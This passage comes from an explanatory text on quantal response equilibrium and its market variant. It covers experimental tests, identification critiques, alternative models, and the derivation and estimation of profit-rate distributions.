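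Logit equilibrium gets the direction of the changes right, but not their size. With one temperature for both players, the best fit to the 320-cent game is about 23 cents, which gives 83 per cent Top and 24 per cent Left. No common temperature gives more than 85 per cent Top. At 23 cents, the model predicts 36 per cent Top and 61 per cent Left in the 44-cent game, but the players chose Top 8 per cent of the time and Left 80 per cent.

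The Nash prediction fails by more in the traveller's dilemma. Two players each claim a whole number of cents from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower claim, and the player who claimed more also pays a penalty R to the other. If R is above one cent, undercutting any expected claim above 180 by one cent earns more than matching it, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 180.

With R at 180 cents, nearly 80 per cent of Goeree and Holt's 50 subjects chose 180, and the average claim was 201. With R at 5 cents, about the same share claimed 300, the maximum, and the average was 280. Claims were higher when R was small because claiming too much lost less money. If the other player claims 290, then claiming 300 instead of 289 loses 9 cents when R is 5 and 359 cents when R is 180. In a QRE, players often make mistakes that lose them little, and because each player expects the other to claim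 more as a result, both have more reason to raise their own claims.

In 1999 Monica Capra, Goeree and colleagues reported an experiment in which subjects repeatedly played a version of the traveler's dilemma with changing partners and claims between 80 and 200. For penalties of 5, 10, 20, 25, 50 and 80, the average claims in the last three periods were 195, 186, 119, 138, 85 and 81. Claims fell as the penalty rose, except between penalties of 20 and 25, although the Nash prediction was 80 for every penalty. Claims in the last five periods were close to a logit equilibrium.

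### Can quantal response equilibrium fit anything?

These successes depend on the assumption that errors follow the logit form. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, without this assumption, any observed frequencies in a single game with finitely many actions are a QRE for some distribution of errors, as long as every action has a positive probability. This remains true if the errors must have mean zero and be independent across a player's actions, or if they may be dependent but must have the same distribution for every action.

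The argument is short when each player has two actions. Suppose that in the game from the previous section, in which Row earns 9 at Up and Left, Row plays Up 10 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 50 per cent of the time. Row's behaviour is strange, since Up is worth 4 more to Row than Down at these frequencies. But because the analyst has observed Column's play, Row's problem is an ordinary choice between two known payoffs. Let Row's error on Up be zero, and let the error on Down be +5 with probability 0.9 and −45 with probability 0.1. The error on Down has mean zero, and Down looks better than Up exactly 90 per cent of the time.

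The same method works for Column. Left is worth 0.8 more than Right, so if the error on Right is +1 or −1 with equal probability, Column chooses Right half the time. Each player now responds to the other's actual frequencies, so the strange behaviour is a QRE.

Giving the two errors the same distribution does not prevent this. For example, Row's error on Up could be uniform between −25 and 25, and the error on Down could be 5 higher, except that values above 25 wrap round to the bottom of the range. Both errors are then uniform with mean zero. Wrapping happens 10 per cent of the time, so Row again chooses Down the other 90 per cent.

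Haile and colleagues say that their result is not a criticism of QRE itself. It means that a good fit in one game, however many times people play it, is informative only to the extent that the assumptions about errors rule out some outcomes. Logit errors do, since they confine the predictions to a curve, but the restriction can be weak. In a three-by-three game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, logit equilibrium gives one of Row's actions almost no probability once λ passes a threshold. Above that threshold, varying λ can produce nearly any split between the other two actions in which the Nash action is at least as common. Haile and colleagues recommend simulating the range of outcomes that a specification allows before drawing conclusions from its fit.

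### What can rule it out

Goeree and colleagues responded with regular QRE, whose four axioms the previous section listed. The most important axiom is monotonicity, under which an action with a higher expected payoff is more likely to be chosen. It excludes Row's strange behaviour, but also some error distributions that look reasonable. For example, if three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, with independent normal errors of variance 10, 0.01 and 0.01, the agent picks the worst option about a quarter of the time and the middle one almost never. (Goeree and colleagues put the first figure near a half, which would require a much larger variance.) They knew of no systematic evidence that people behave like this.

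Changing a game's payoffs gives a strong test of regular QRE. In Goeree and Holt's matching pennies games, regular QRE requires Top to be played more than 50 per cent of the time and Left between 12.5 and 50 per cent in the 320-cent game, and Top less than 50 per cent and Left between 50 and 91 per cent in the 44-cent game. Each region covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of choice frequencies, and the two touch only where both players choose 50/50. The observed frequencies in each game fall inside that game's region.

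In a two-by-two game, a logit model with a separate precision for each player can produce every point in the region, so it restricts play no further. Goeree and colleagues prove this for a similar game. Matching play in the 320-cent game, for instance, takes a temperature of 3.5 cents for Row and 22 cents for Column.

Haile and colleagues prefer tests that compare several games and assume invariance, meaning that the distribution of errors stays the same when payoffs change. With two actions, an action must not become less likely when its advantage in expected payoff rises. With more actions, the analyst ranks them by how much their payoffs improved relative to the average, and the total probability of the top action, the top two and so on must not fall. They also discuss games in which the experimenter removes some of a player's actions while the opponent's behaviour stays fixed. Each remaining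 action must then be at least as likely as before.

Goeree and Holt's three games pass the two-action test. Given Column's observed play, Top was worth 4.8 cents less to Row than Bottom in the 44-cent game, 1.6 cents less in the 80-cent game and 11.2 cents more in the 320-cent game. Row chose Top 8, 48 and 96 per cent of the time. Given Row's observed play, Left was worth 33.6 cents more to Column than Right in the 44-cent game, 1.6 cents more in the 80-cent game and 36.8 cents less in the 320-cent game. Column chose Left 80, 48 and 16 per cent of the time.

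But Row's choices swung across almost the whole range for a difference of 16 cents, while Column's moved less for a difference of 70 cents. The experimenters assigned the roles at random, so it is hard to see why Row players would be so much more precise.

### Precision across games and payoff scales

The strictest test is to estimate λ in one game and use it to predict behaviour in another. Most studies instead estimate a new λ for each treatment, and those that have tried the test report mixed results. According to Haile and colleagues, Capra and her co-authors explained the effect of the penalty in the traveller's dilemma with one distribution of errors. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally tested whether the distribution was constant in their auctions and rejected that hypothesis. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong reported in 2004 that a fixed distribution predicts poorly across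 different games, and suggested that the best distribution depends on the scale of the payoffs.

Logit handles changes of scale poorly because it assumes errors of a fixed size. Goeree and colleagues remark that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. One alternative is Luce's power rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to its payoff raised to the power 1/μ, where μ measures the noise. Suppose two actions pay 2 and 1. Logit with T = 1 gives the better one a probability of 0.73, and the power rule with μ = 1 gives it 0.67. If the payoffs are 200 and 100, the logit probability is practically 1, while the power rule still gives 0.67.

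Susan Laury and Charles Holt found in 2002 that choices did not become less variable when they raised the stakes from several dollars to several hundred, which favours the power rule over logit. But the power rule requires positive payoffs, and adding a constant to every payoff changes its predictions. With payoffs of 102 and 101, it gives the better action a probability of 0.502, while logit still gives 0.73. An analyst therefore has to decide whether people respond to payoff differences or ratios, and an experiment with only one payoff scale cannot settle this.

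### Wrong beliefs

Row's apparent precision in the 320-cent game depends on assuming that Row players knew Column would choose Left only 16 per cent of the time. They played the game once, so they had no chance to find out. If they expected 50 per cent, Top's expected payoff was 120 cents higher, and choosing it 96 per cent of the time implies a temperature of 38 cents instead of 3.5.

Friedman (2019) tested beliefs directly by asking subjects what they expected their opponents to do, and also recorded the subjects' own choices. Both beliefs and actions were noisy, and both departed systematically from axioms that generalise best responses and correct beliefs. His explanation is partly that a subject's role affects how strategically the subject thinks.

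M equilibrium, which Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed in 2021, drops the requirement of correct beliefs. Players must choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, but their beliefs may be wrong as long as they rank the actions in the right order. In the 320-cent game, a Row player who expects Left half the time is wrong about Column but right that Top is better. The theory has no parameters to fit, and predicts a set of choices and a set of beliefs. In their review in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, Gui and Taşkesen (2025) note that M equilibrium includes every quantal response equilibrium, and that later work found its predictions too permissive in some applications. It is better suited to testing whether behaviour is roughly sensible than to forecasting frequencies.

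Level-k models replace equilibrium with a limited number of steps of reasoning. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays the best response to level 1, and so on. In the 320-cent game, a level-1 Row player chooses Top, as 96 per cent of subjects did, and a level-2 Column player therefore chooses Right, as 84 per cent did. In the traveller's dilemma, a level-1 player claims 290 when R is 5 and 180 when R is 180, which is close to what most people did.

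These models suit games that people play once, while the assumption of correct beliefs becomes more plausible as players gain experience. The models' weakness is that the analyst has to assume how level-0 players behave and estimate how many players are at each level. Players in the plain level-k model also never make mistakes, so researchers often add noise. Goeree and Holt discuss a version in which the noise increases with each step of reasoning.

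Evans and Prokopenko combine the two ideas in their quantal hierarchy model. A player reasons about the opponent's reasoning as if moving down a game tree, and each step uses some of the player's limited capacity to process information, leaving less for later steps. One parameter sets the amount of noise and another sets how quickly the capacity shrinks. Level-k behaviour, QRE and Nash equilibrium are limiting cases of the model.

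### Why logit?

Haile and colleagues' objection makes the choice of error distribution matter a great deal, and analysts have often chosen logit for convenience. Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, give a better justification for logit. They consider rules that assign a set of predictions to every finite game, and impose two conditions. First, players must choose actions with lower expected payoffs less often. The second condition, bracketing, applies when people play two unrelated games at once and receive the sum of the payoffs. If p is a prediction for one game and q for the other, then playing p and q independently must be one of the predictions for the pair, though not necessarily the only one.

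Their first theorem shows that these conditions characterise Nash equilibrium and logit QRE. An example shows why the exponential form appears. Suppose a player in game G chooses the better of two actions with odds of 3 to 1 when it is worth 1 more. In game H the better action is worth 1.9 more, and the odds are r to 1. If the player faces two copies of G and one of H together, choosing well in both copies of G and badly in H earns 0.1 more than doing the reverse, so it must be at least as likely. Under independent play it is 9/r times as likely as the reverse, so r cannot exceed 9. If the better action in H were worth 2.1 more, r would have to be at least 9.

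Odds of 3 to 1 for a difference of 1 therefore imply odds of 9 to 1 for a difference of 2. Comparisons with other numbers of copies show that the odds are exp(λ × difference) for every difference. If players never choose the worse action, the odds are infinite and the result is Nash equilibrium.

The theorem does not establish that people satisfy its conditions. There is some evidence for bracketing, since Bland (2019) found that most subjects treated combined games separately even when doing so cost them money. But the conditions also imply a single λ for every game, which tests of constant precision often reject. Either people violate one of the conditions or experimenters are measuring payoffs in the wrong units.

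The second theorem weakens the condition on payoffs, requiring only that a player be less likely to choose an action when its distribution of payoffs is worse, meaning that the chance of exceeding any given amount is never higher and sometimes lower. Players then respond to a single number that summarises the distribution in the same way in every game. If this summary also scales with the payoffs, then by the third theorem it must be a weighted average of the lowest payoff, the highest payoff and the mean, and players have logit responses to it.

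This could matter for Goeree and Holt's data. In the 320-cent game, Top gave Row a mean advantage of 11 cents. A weight of a tenth on the highest payoff would raise the measured advantage to 34 cents, so a less extreme precision would account for Row choosing Top 96 per cent of the time.

### Errors whose connections nobody knows

Gui and Taşkesen assume that a player knows the distribution of errors for each action separately, but not how the errors for different actions are related. For example, a shop that tries different prices can learn how far off its profit forecast tends to be at each price. It can't learn whether the errors at different prices move together, because it never sees what the other prices would have earned in the same week. Among all the ways the errors could be related, the player assumes the one that maximizes the expected value of the best action.

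Suppose two actions have the same known payoff, and each has an error of +1 or −1 with equal probability. With errors included, the higher of the two payoffs exceeds the known payoff on average by 0 if the errors always agree, by 0.5 if they are independent, and by 1 if they are always opposite, because one error is then always +1. The optimistic player therefore assumes that they are opposite, and chooses each action with the probability that it comes out best under this belief. Gui and Taşkesen call it a statistical equilibrium of optimistic beliefs when every player does this in response to the others' actual strategies.

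An equilibrium provably exists when the set of possible beliefs is convex and compact and satisfies conditions on its moments. When players know the separate distributions but nothing about how they are connected, the equilibria are also the Nash equilibria of a modified game, in which each payoff includes a smooth term that depends on those distributions. This makes the equilibria practical to compute, and some distributions reproduce the logit rule.

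If the analyst can pick any set of possible beliefs, the model can fit any behaviour, as unrestricted QRE can. Fixing the separate distribution of each error makes the model testable again. With Haile and colleagues' wrapped errors, the analyst chose the connection between the errors to fit the data, whereas here the player's optimism determines it. The model can also avoid logit's problem with near-identical options, such as the red and blue buses. Gui and Taşkesen show this in simulations but did not test it on human players' choices.

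## Quantal response statistical equilibrium: setting up and solving a market model

Fitting a quantal response equilibrium requires a list of payoffs and a record of who chose what, but company accounts contain neither. A QRSE model makes up for the missing data with a short theory of competition, which Scharfenaker and Foley take from Adam Smith.

In Smith's account, capital moves towards high profit rates, and its arrival lowers them. Profit rates therefore keep returning towards an average, though nobody intends this.

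This pull works within lines of business, so a new hotel lowers returns for nearby hotels but not for watchmakers. Scharfenaker therefore divides the economy into many small markets, such as watches or hospitality, and treats each entry or exit as an event in one of them. The accounts list firms rather than markets, so each firm's profit rate has to stand in for its market's, which is a rough substitute when a firm operates in several markets.

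### One distribution, two theories

The unknown is the joint distribution f[a, x] of actions (enter or exit) and profit rates. It can be written in two ways:

$$f[a,x] = f[a \mid x]\,f[x] = f[x \mid a]\,f[a]$$

The conditional distribution f[a|x] gives the probability that a firm enters or exits when the profit rate is x, so it contains a theory of behaviour. The conditional f[x|a] gives the distribution of profit rates among entering firms and among exiting firms. Scharfenaker and Foley treat it as a theory of competition because it should reflect how entry and exit affect profits.

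Scharfenaker adds that f[x|a] would equal f[x] if actions had no effect on outcomes, but that can't be right in general. Firms that responded to profit rates without affecting them would still enter mostly where profits were high, so entrants would have higher profit rates than leavers. By Bayes' theorem, f[x|a] = f[a|x] f[x] / f[a]. Once the modeller has chosen f[a|x], the rule for behaviour, only f[x] remains to be found, and a theory of competition can only work by restricting it.

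### The derivation

**Behaviour.** Let the payoff difference between entering and leaving be x − μ, where μ is the indifference point. The logit rule, derived earlier for a single agent, gives

$$f[\text{enter} \mid x] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-\mu)/T}}, \qquad f[\text{enter} \mid x] - f[\text{exit} \mid x] = \tanh\Big(\frac{x-\mu}{2T}\Big)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. If μ is 10 per cent, T is 5 percentage points and the profit rate is 15 per cent, then 73 per cent of firms enter and 27 per cent leave, a difference of 0.46.

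**Competition.** Entrants tend to have profit rates above the centre ξ, and leavers below it. Competition narrows the gap, because entrants drive down the high rates that attracted them and leavers raise the low rates they are escaping. The model represents this by an upper limit δ on the gap, with each side weighted by how common the action is:

$$f[\text{enter}]\,E[x-\xi \mid \text{enter}] - f[\text{exit}]\,E[x-\xi \mid \text{exit}] \le \delta$$

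Each term on the left is an integral over x. The first, for example, is the integral of f[enter|x] f[x] (x − ξ). Subtracting the second leaves the difference between the two entry and exit probabilities, so the constraint becomes

$$\int \tanh\Big(\frac{x-\mu}{2T}\Big)(x-\xi)\,f[x]\,dx \le \delta$$

**Entropy.** Many distributions f[x] satisfy this inequality, and the model selects the one that gives the joint distribution the highest entropy. As in the earlier case where only profit rates were known, the joint entropy splits into the entropy of f[x] plus the average entropy of the action at each x. Write H(x) for the entropy of the action at profit rate x. The logit rule determines H(x), so f[x] is the only thing left to vary:

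$$\mathcal{L} = -\int f \ln f\,dx + \int f\,H(x)\,dx - \lambda\Big(\int f\,dx - 1\Big) - \gamma\Big(\int \tanh\Big(\frac{x-\mu}{2T}\Big)(x-\xi)\,f\,dx - \delta\Big)$$

**Solution.** Setting the derivative with respect to f[x] to zero at each x gives

$$-\ln f[x] - 1 + H(x) - \lambda - \gamma \tanh\Big(\frac{x-\mu}{2T}\Big)(x-\xi) = 0$$

and therefore

$$f[x] = \frac{1}{Z}\; e^{H(x)}\; e^{-\gamma \tanh\left(\frac{x-\mu}{2T}\right)(x-\xi)}$$

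where Z makes the total probability one. Multiplying f[x] by f[enter|x] gives the number the accounts lack, which is how many of the firms at each profit rate are entering.

The factor exp(H(x)) lies between 1 and 2. It is 2 at the indifference point μ, where entering and leaving are equally likely, so the same profit rate can occur with either of two equally probable actions. Far from μ, almost every firm takes the same action, and the factor is close to 1.

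The multiplier γ is the shadow price of the competition limit, so letting the gap widen by 0.01 would raise the maximum entropy by about 0.01γ. Foley and Scharfenaker use its inverse, S = 1/γ, which has the units of a profit rate, and interpret it as the scale on which competition equalises profits.

### Why the limit is an upper one

Spreading out the distribution of profit rates raises its entropy and also widens the gap between entrants and leavers. Maximising entropy therefore widens the gap, and only an upper limit on the gap can stop it. With a lower limit instead, the distribution could spread forever. For the same reason, the solution always reaches the upper limit, so it makes no difference whether the modeller writes the constraint with "at most" or "equals".

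If entry and exit had no effect on profit rates, there would be no limit and γ would be zero. The formula would reduce to f[x] proportional to exp(H(x)), which never falls below 1. The area under this curve is infinite, so it can't be scaled into a probability distribution, and the model has no equilibrium. Any positive γ makes the area finite.

The limit δ measures only how much effect entry and exit have, not how entry lowers profits, whether through prices, wages or crowded locations. A modeller who wants to predict the effect of a subsidy to new entrants also needs a theory of that process.

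### Calculating the curve

The normalising constant Z has no known closed form. Scharfenaker calls this more of an inconvenience than an obstacle, since the calculation takes a few columns in a spreadsheet:

1. Choose T, μ, ξ and γ, and list values of x at small, even steps over a wide range.
2. Calculate the entry probability at each x, and from it H(x) and the tanh term.
3. Calculate exp(H(x) − γ tanh((x − μ)/2T)(x − ξ)) at each x.
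4. Add up the results, multiply by the step size to get Z, and divide each result by Z.
5. Calculate the gap from the finished curve. If δ was the known quantity, adjust γ until the gap matches it.

With T = 1, γ = 1 and μ = ξ = 0, the entry probability at x = 0 is 0.5, H is 0.693 and the tanh term is zero, so the height before normalising is 2, which is the peak. At x = 1 the entry probability is 0.73, H is 0.582 and the tanh term is 0.462, so the height is exp(0.120) = 1.13, or 0.56 of the peak. The heights at x = 2 and x = 4 are 0.16 and 0.012 of the peak.

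Integrating the curve gives Z = 5.11 and a peak density of 0.39. The average profit rate is 0.54 for entering firms and −0.54 for leaving firms. Half the firms are entering and half are leaving, so the gap δ, which weights each average by its share of firms, is also 0.54.

When μ = ξ, measuring x in units of T leaves γT as the only parameter, so the shape of the curve depends only on this product. With T = 0.02 and γ = 50, for example, the relative heights are again 0.56, 0.16 and 0.012, now at 2, 4 and 8 percentage points from the centre.

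### The Laplace and normal limits

As T approaches zero, every firm above μ enters and every firm below it leaves. With μ = ξ, the tanh term becomes 1 on one side of the centre and −1 on the other, and H(x) becomes zero everywhere except at the centre. What remains is

$$f[x] \propto e^{-\gamma |x-\mu|}$$

This is the Laplace distribution with scale 1/γ. In this limit, δ is exactly the average absolute distance from the centre, which is also 1/γ. For firms that respond perfectly to profits in a market with finite feedback, the model therefore predicts the sharp-peaked curve that Scharfenaker and Semieniuk found in profit rates.

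Scharfenaker considers this an improvement on his earlier work with Semieniuk, which he says rationalised the Laplace curve after the fact without modelling how entry and exit shape the distribution. The direct maximum entropy derivation fixes the average absolute distance from the centre, which would mean firms mind exceeding a target profit rate as much as falling short of it. Firms want the highest rate they can get, and in the QRSE derivation competition pulls high rates down.

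The limit also lets Scharfenaker answer Paulo dos Santos and Jangho Yang, who objected that QRSE attributes the whole distribution of outcomes to people's limited ability to process information. Scharfenaker points out that profit rates stay spread out even when T is zero and people are perfectly attentive, so feedback must account for part of the spread.

Just above T = 0, the curve has a narrow spike at the centre that approaches twice the height of the Laplace peak, because exp(H) is 2 at μ for any positive T. The spike is only a few T wide, so it is lost in the middle bar of a histogram with wider bins. This is one reason why a T of exactly zero is hard to tell from a very small one.

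The distribution approaches a normal curve when γT is large. Profit rates then stay within a small fraction of T from the centre, where tanh(u) is almost equal to u and H(x) is almost constant at ln 2. The exponent becomes −γ(x − μ)²/2T, which gives a normal curve with variance T/γ. Scharfenaker lets T and γ grow together, which keeps the variance finite. If only T grows, the curve is still bell-shaped but keeps getting wider and flatter.

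The table shows heights relative to the peak for the two limits and the worked example.

| Distance from centre | Laplace, scale 1 | QRSE, T = 1, γ = 1 | Normal, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.0003 |

The worked curve is close to the normal near the centre and to the Laplace in the tails. According to Blackwell's *A Behavioral Foundation for Commonly Observed Distributions of Financial and Economic Data*, a simple symmetric QRSE can fit Laplace, normal, logistic and Student's t distributions. Student's t tails shrink as a power of x, whereas QRSE tails shrink exponentially, so the fit to Student's t can hold only over a limited range. This flexibility also makes a good fit weaker evidence for the theory, since many other processes produce curves of these shapes.

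The normal limit with a finite variance requires γ to grow without bound, whereas without feedback γ is zero and there is no equilibrium. Scharfenaker's 2020 survey interprets the normal curve as the outcome without feedback, when independent decisions add up, but this doesn't follow from the formula. In this model, a bell-shaped curve in the data would suggest that firms respond weakly to profit differences and that their moves have a strong effect.

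### A factor of two

Published formulas differ on whether the tanh term contains T or 2T, mostly because papers define payoffs differently. In Evans and Prokopenko, one action has payoff x − μ and the other has payoff −(x − μ), a difference of 2(x − μ). *Labor Market Segmentation and Immigrant Competition*, which models workers moving between groups of jobs, uses the same payoffs. The tanh term is then tanh((x − μ)/T), and the same behaviour gives a T twice as large as under the convention used here, so an estimate of 0.04 in such a paper corresponds to 0.02 in the formulas above. The variance in the normal limit becomes T/2γ, as in Scharfenaker's 2020 survey.

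Foley and Scharfenaker's 2024 paper mixes the two conventions. Its entry probabilities imply a payoff difference of x − μ, but its tanh term has T where those probabilities require 2T. At a profit rate one T above μ, 73 per cent of firms enter, so the probabilities of entering and not entering differ by 0.46, but the printed term gives 0.76. Anyone programming the model should calculate this difference from the entry probabilities, not from the printed tanh term. Readers should also check which payoffs each paper used before comparing values of T across papers.

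### When expectations and the market differ

So far μ and ξ have been equal, which makes the curve symmetric. Scharfenaker also considers agents whose indifference point μ differs from the centre ξ. He calls their expectations unfulfilled and measures the difference by ζ = μ − ξ. In one of his examples, μ = 2, ξ = 0 and T = γ = 1, so firms are indifferent only at a profit rate of 2, while competition pushes rates towards 0.

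The resulting curve peaks at about 1.2 and has a longer left tail. Profit rates three units below the peak are about four times as common as rates three units above it. Between 0 and 2, most firms leave even though their profit rates are above the centre. In Smith's account, leaving raises profit rates, so nothing pushes these rates down and probability accumulates there. Above 2, most firms enter, and the curve falls quickly.

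The average profit rate in this example is 0.99 although the centre, ξ, is 0, so ζ is not the difference between what firms expect and what they get on average. In the normal limit, the exponent is −γ(x − μ)(x − ξ)/2T, and completing the square shows that the mean is halfway between μ and ξ. Data from such a market would identify this midpoint but not the gap between μ and ξ. The average does stay close to ξ when T is close to zero and the gap is small compared with 1/γ.

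The example also violates one of the model's premises. Scharfenaker motivates the competition constraint by assuming that leavers earn less than ξ on average and entrants more. Here leavers earn 0.66 on average and entrants 1.71, so both averages are above ξ. Only 31 per cent of firms are entering, and the model has no condition that makes entry and exit balance. With a gap of 0.5 instead of 2, leavers do earn less than ξ on average, so the interpretation is safer when the gap is small compared with the spread of the data.

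An asymmetric curve can arise even when firms' expectations are correct. Suppose that firms judge the centre correctly but must pay a cost c to enter, such as a licence fee. The payoff difference is then x − ξ − c, which is the same as setting μ = ξ + c. Scharfenaker notes this equivalence, with c/2 in place of c because he uses the other payoff convention. Profit data alone therefore cannot show whether firms were too optimistic or faced an entry cost.

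### The 2017 form and the later form

The formula derived above comes from Scharfenaker's later work. Scharfenaker and Foley's original model differs in two ways. It puts x rather than x − ξ in the competition constraint, and it adds a separate constraint that the average of x must equal ξ. With κ as the multiplier on the average, the solution is

$$f[x] \propto e^{H(x)}\; e^{-\kappa x}\; e^{-\gamma \tanh\left(\frac{x-\mu}{2T}\right)x}$$

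(The 2017 paper writes γ for the multiplier on the average and β for the competition multiplier, and Evans and Prokopenko write γ and ρ. A γ from those papers is not the feedback strength.)

The two forms have different tails. In the original form, the tanh term approaches 1 far to the right, where the density shrinks like exp(−(γ + κ)x), and −1 far to the left, where it shrinks like exp(−(γ − κ)|x|). With γ = 1 and κ = 0.25, the density falls by a factor of 2.7 for every 0.8 units on the right and every 1.33 units on the left, so ten units out the left tail is about 150 times as thick as the right. The multiplier κ must be smaller than γ in absolute value, or one of the tails would not shrink. In the later form, the density shrinks like exp(−γ|x − ξ|) on both sides, whatever the value of μ. Even in the skewed example, the heights six units on either side of ξ differ by only about a third.

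A modeller should therefore check the far tails of the data before choosing a form. The later form cannot reproduce data that fall off more steeply on one side on a logarithmic scale, however large the gap between μ and ξ.

Scharfenaker's 2020 survey combines the two forms and gives the extra multiplier an economic meaning. If entry and exit have different effects, the model needs separate limits for entrants and leavers, with multipliers γ₁ and γ₂. These two limits are equivalent to a single competition constraint with multiplier γ = (γ₁ + γ₂)/2 and a constraint on the average with multiplier κ = (γ₁ − γ₂)/2. The right tail then shrinks at the rate γ₁ and the left tail at the rate γ₂. In the example above, the thinner right tail would mean that a firm's entry lowers profit rates more than its exit raises them.

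The symbol ξ also changes meaning. In the original form it equals the average of the data, and Evans and Prokopenko set it to the observed average before fitting anything. In the later form it is a location to estimate, which can lie some way from the average. So μ − ξ is a different quantity in each form, even when two papers analyse the same market.

Another weakness of the original form is that its results depend on where zero is set on the profit-rate scale. Adding a constant c to every profit rate changes the gap by c(f[enter] − f[exit]), which is zero only when entry and exit balance. Scharfenaker and Foley sensibly measured profit rates as deviations from the average. Applying the formula to raw profit rates would impose a slightly different theory of competition.

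### Comparison with quantal response equilibrium

According to Scharfenaker and Foley, both approaches treat behaviour as inherently random and give every available action a positive probability, so they predict outcomes that keep fluctuating without any outside disturbance. Both also usually adopt the logit rule, which Scharfenaker and Foley justify by its frequent appearance in real behaviour.

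The main differences they list between QRSE and QRE are that agents in a market respond to the distribution of outcomes instead of to particular opponents, and that the competition constraint has no parallel in a game, where the analyst would have to specify how one firm's entry affects another's profit. They also differ in origin, since QRSE comes from Jaynes's work on inference and QRE generalises Nash equilibrium.

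Two more differences follow from the formulas. *Quantal response equilibrium for the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Markov strategies* emphasises that players' expectations in a QRE must match the equilibrium choice probabilities, whereas a QRSE allows μ to differ from ξ. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* derives logit equilibrium from a separate entropy problem for each player, whereas Scharfenaker and Foley maximise the joint entropy of actions and outcomes for the market as a whole.

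### Is a market model the limit of a game?

Scharfenaker says that a QRSE, unlike a QRE, cannot be reduced to strategic interaction among individuals. This is worth testing, because it would be reassuring if the market model were simply a QRE with very many players.

Suppose a large number of firms decide simultaneously whether to enter a market. The market's profit rate is 20 per cent if nobody enters and falls steadily to zero if everybody does, while staying out pays 10 per cent. In the logit equilibrium, about half the firms enter at any temperature. Chance variation in the number of entrants gives the profit rate a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point with 100 firms and 0.1 with 10,000. As the number of firms grows, the distribution narrows to a single profit rate, so this game cannot produce the persistent spread in the company accounts.

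Profit rates would still vary if there were many small markets. Suppose each has ten potential entrants and a profit rate of 21 per cent minus 2 points for every firm that enters, and that staying out earns 10 per cent. Each firm again enters with probability one half, and profit rates have a standard deviation of about 3 points across markets. But a market with three entrants has a profit rate of 15 per cent, and one with seven has a rate of 7 per cent, so entry is less common where profit rates are higher, the opposite of what a QRSE assumes. Entrants' markets average 10 per cent and the markets of firms that stayed out average 12, so the gap in the competition constraint is negative and an upper limit on it would have no effect.

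The trouble is the timing. Firms in the game choose before the profit rate exists, while firms in a QRSE respond to a rate they can see. A closer match is a game that goes on over time, with so many firms that each ignores its own effect on the market. Firms respond to the current profit rate by the logit rule, an excess of entry over exit lowers the rate at a proportional speed, and random shocks to demand and costs keep disturbing it. Such a process settles into a stable distribution of profit rates,

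$$f[x] \propto \Big[\cosh\Big(\frac{x-\mu}{2T}\Big)\Big]^{-2\gamma T}$$

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine and γ is now twice the speed of adjustment divided by the variance of the shocks per unit of time. This has the same Laplace limit as the QRSE when T approaches zero, and its tails shrink at the same rate γ. For positive T it is a different curve. At T = γ = 1, its heights at distances of 1, 2 and 4 from the centre are 0.79, 0.42 and 0.07 of the peak, against 0.56, 0.16 and 0.012 for the QRSE.

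With T = 0.6 and γ = 1.53, however, the relative heights in the repeated game are 0.56, 0.16 and 0.008. An analyst who had only profit rates would struggle to distinguish this market from a QRSE with T = 1 and, if the repeated game were the true model, would overestimate the firms' temperature by about two thirds. The spread in the repeated game comes from shocks and would vanish without them, whereas the QRSE derivation doesn't specify a source and only requires the distribution to be as spread out as competition allows.

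## Estimating the market model from outcome data and checking it

An analyst estimates the market model's four parameters (the temperature T, the indifference point μ, the centre ξ and the feedback strength γ) by finding the values whose curve comes closest to the observed distribution of outcomes. The computation is routine, but interpreting a close fit is harder, because the curve describes profit rates and the analyst usually wants to know about behaviour.

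In their study of company accounts, Scharfenaker and Foley left out government bodies and financial firms and used 1975 as a sample year. Their original form of the model also has four parameters, but with κ, the multiplier on the average, in place of ξ.

### From profit rates to estimates

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a sample that plausibly comes from one equilibrium.
2. Sort the outcomes into bins, and let p_k be the share of firms in bin k.
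3. For trial values of the parameters, calculate the height of the curve on a fine grid. Add up the heights within each bin and divide by the total over all bins to get the predicted shares q_k. The total does the job of the normalising constant Z, which has no formula.
4. Calculate the relative entropy D(p‖q), the sum of p_k ln(p_k/q_k).
5. Vary the parameters until D is as small as possible, then repeat the search from other starting points.

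The grid spacing has to be much smaller than T, because the curve bends sharply within a few T of μ. The grid should also cover the same range as the data. For example, *An Information Theory Approach to the Stock and Cryptocurrency Market*, by Emanuele Citera and Francesco De Pretis, drops returns more than eight standard deviations from the mean, so its fitted curve should integrate to one over the remaining range.

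The data must come first in D(p‖q), because a single bin with no firms would make D(q‖p) infinite. In D(p‖q), such a bin contributes zero.

### Relative entropy as a log-likelihood

Minimising relative entropy maximises the likelihood of binned data, as the earlier coin example illustrated, and a short derivation shows why. If N firms fall independently into bins with probabilities q_k, the log-probability of the observed counts n_k is

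$$\ln L = \ln\frac{N!}{\prod_k n_k!} + \sum_k n_k \ln q_k$$

The second term equals N Σ p_k ln q_k. For large N, Stirling's approximation for factorials turns the first into −N Σ p_k ln p_k, and the sum of the two is

$$\ln L \approx -N\,D(p \,\|\, q)$$

The log posterior is this plus the log prior and a constant. With thousands of firms and a fairly flat prior, the posterior depends almost entirely on −ND. The approximation affects only the first term, which does not contain the parameters, so it does not affect comparisons between parameter values.

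The same formula can also be used to measure uncertainty. A program starts from a set of parameter values and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts any change that raises the posterior, and accepts others with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. With 3,000 firms and a flat prior, it accepts a change that raises D by 0.001 with probability exp(−3), or about 0.05. Over many steps, the program visits each region of values roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

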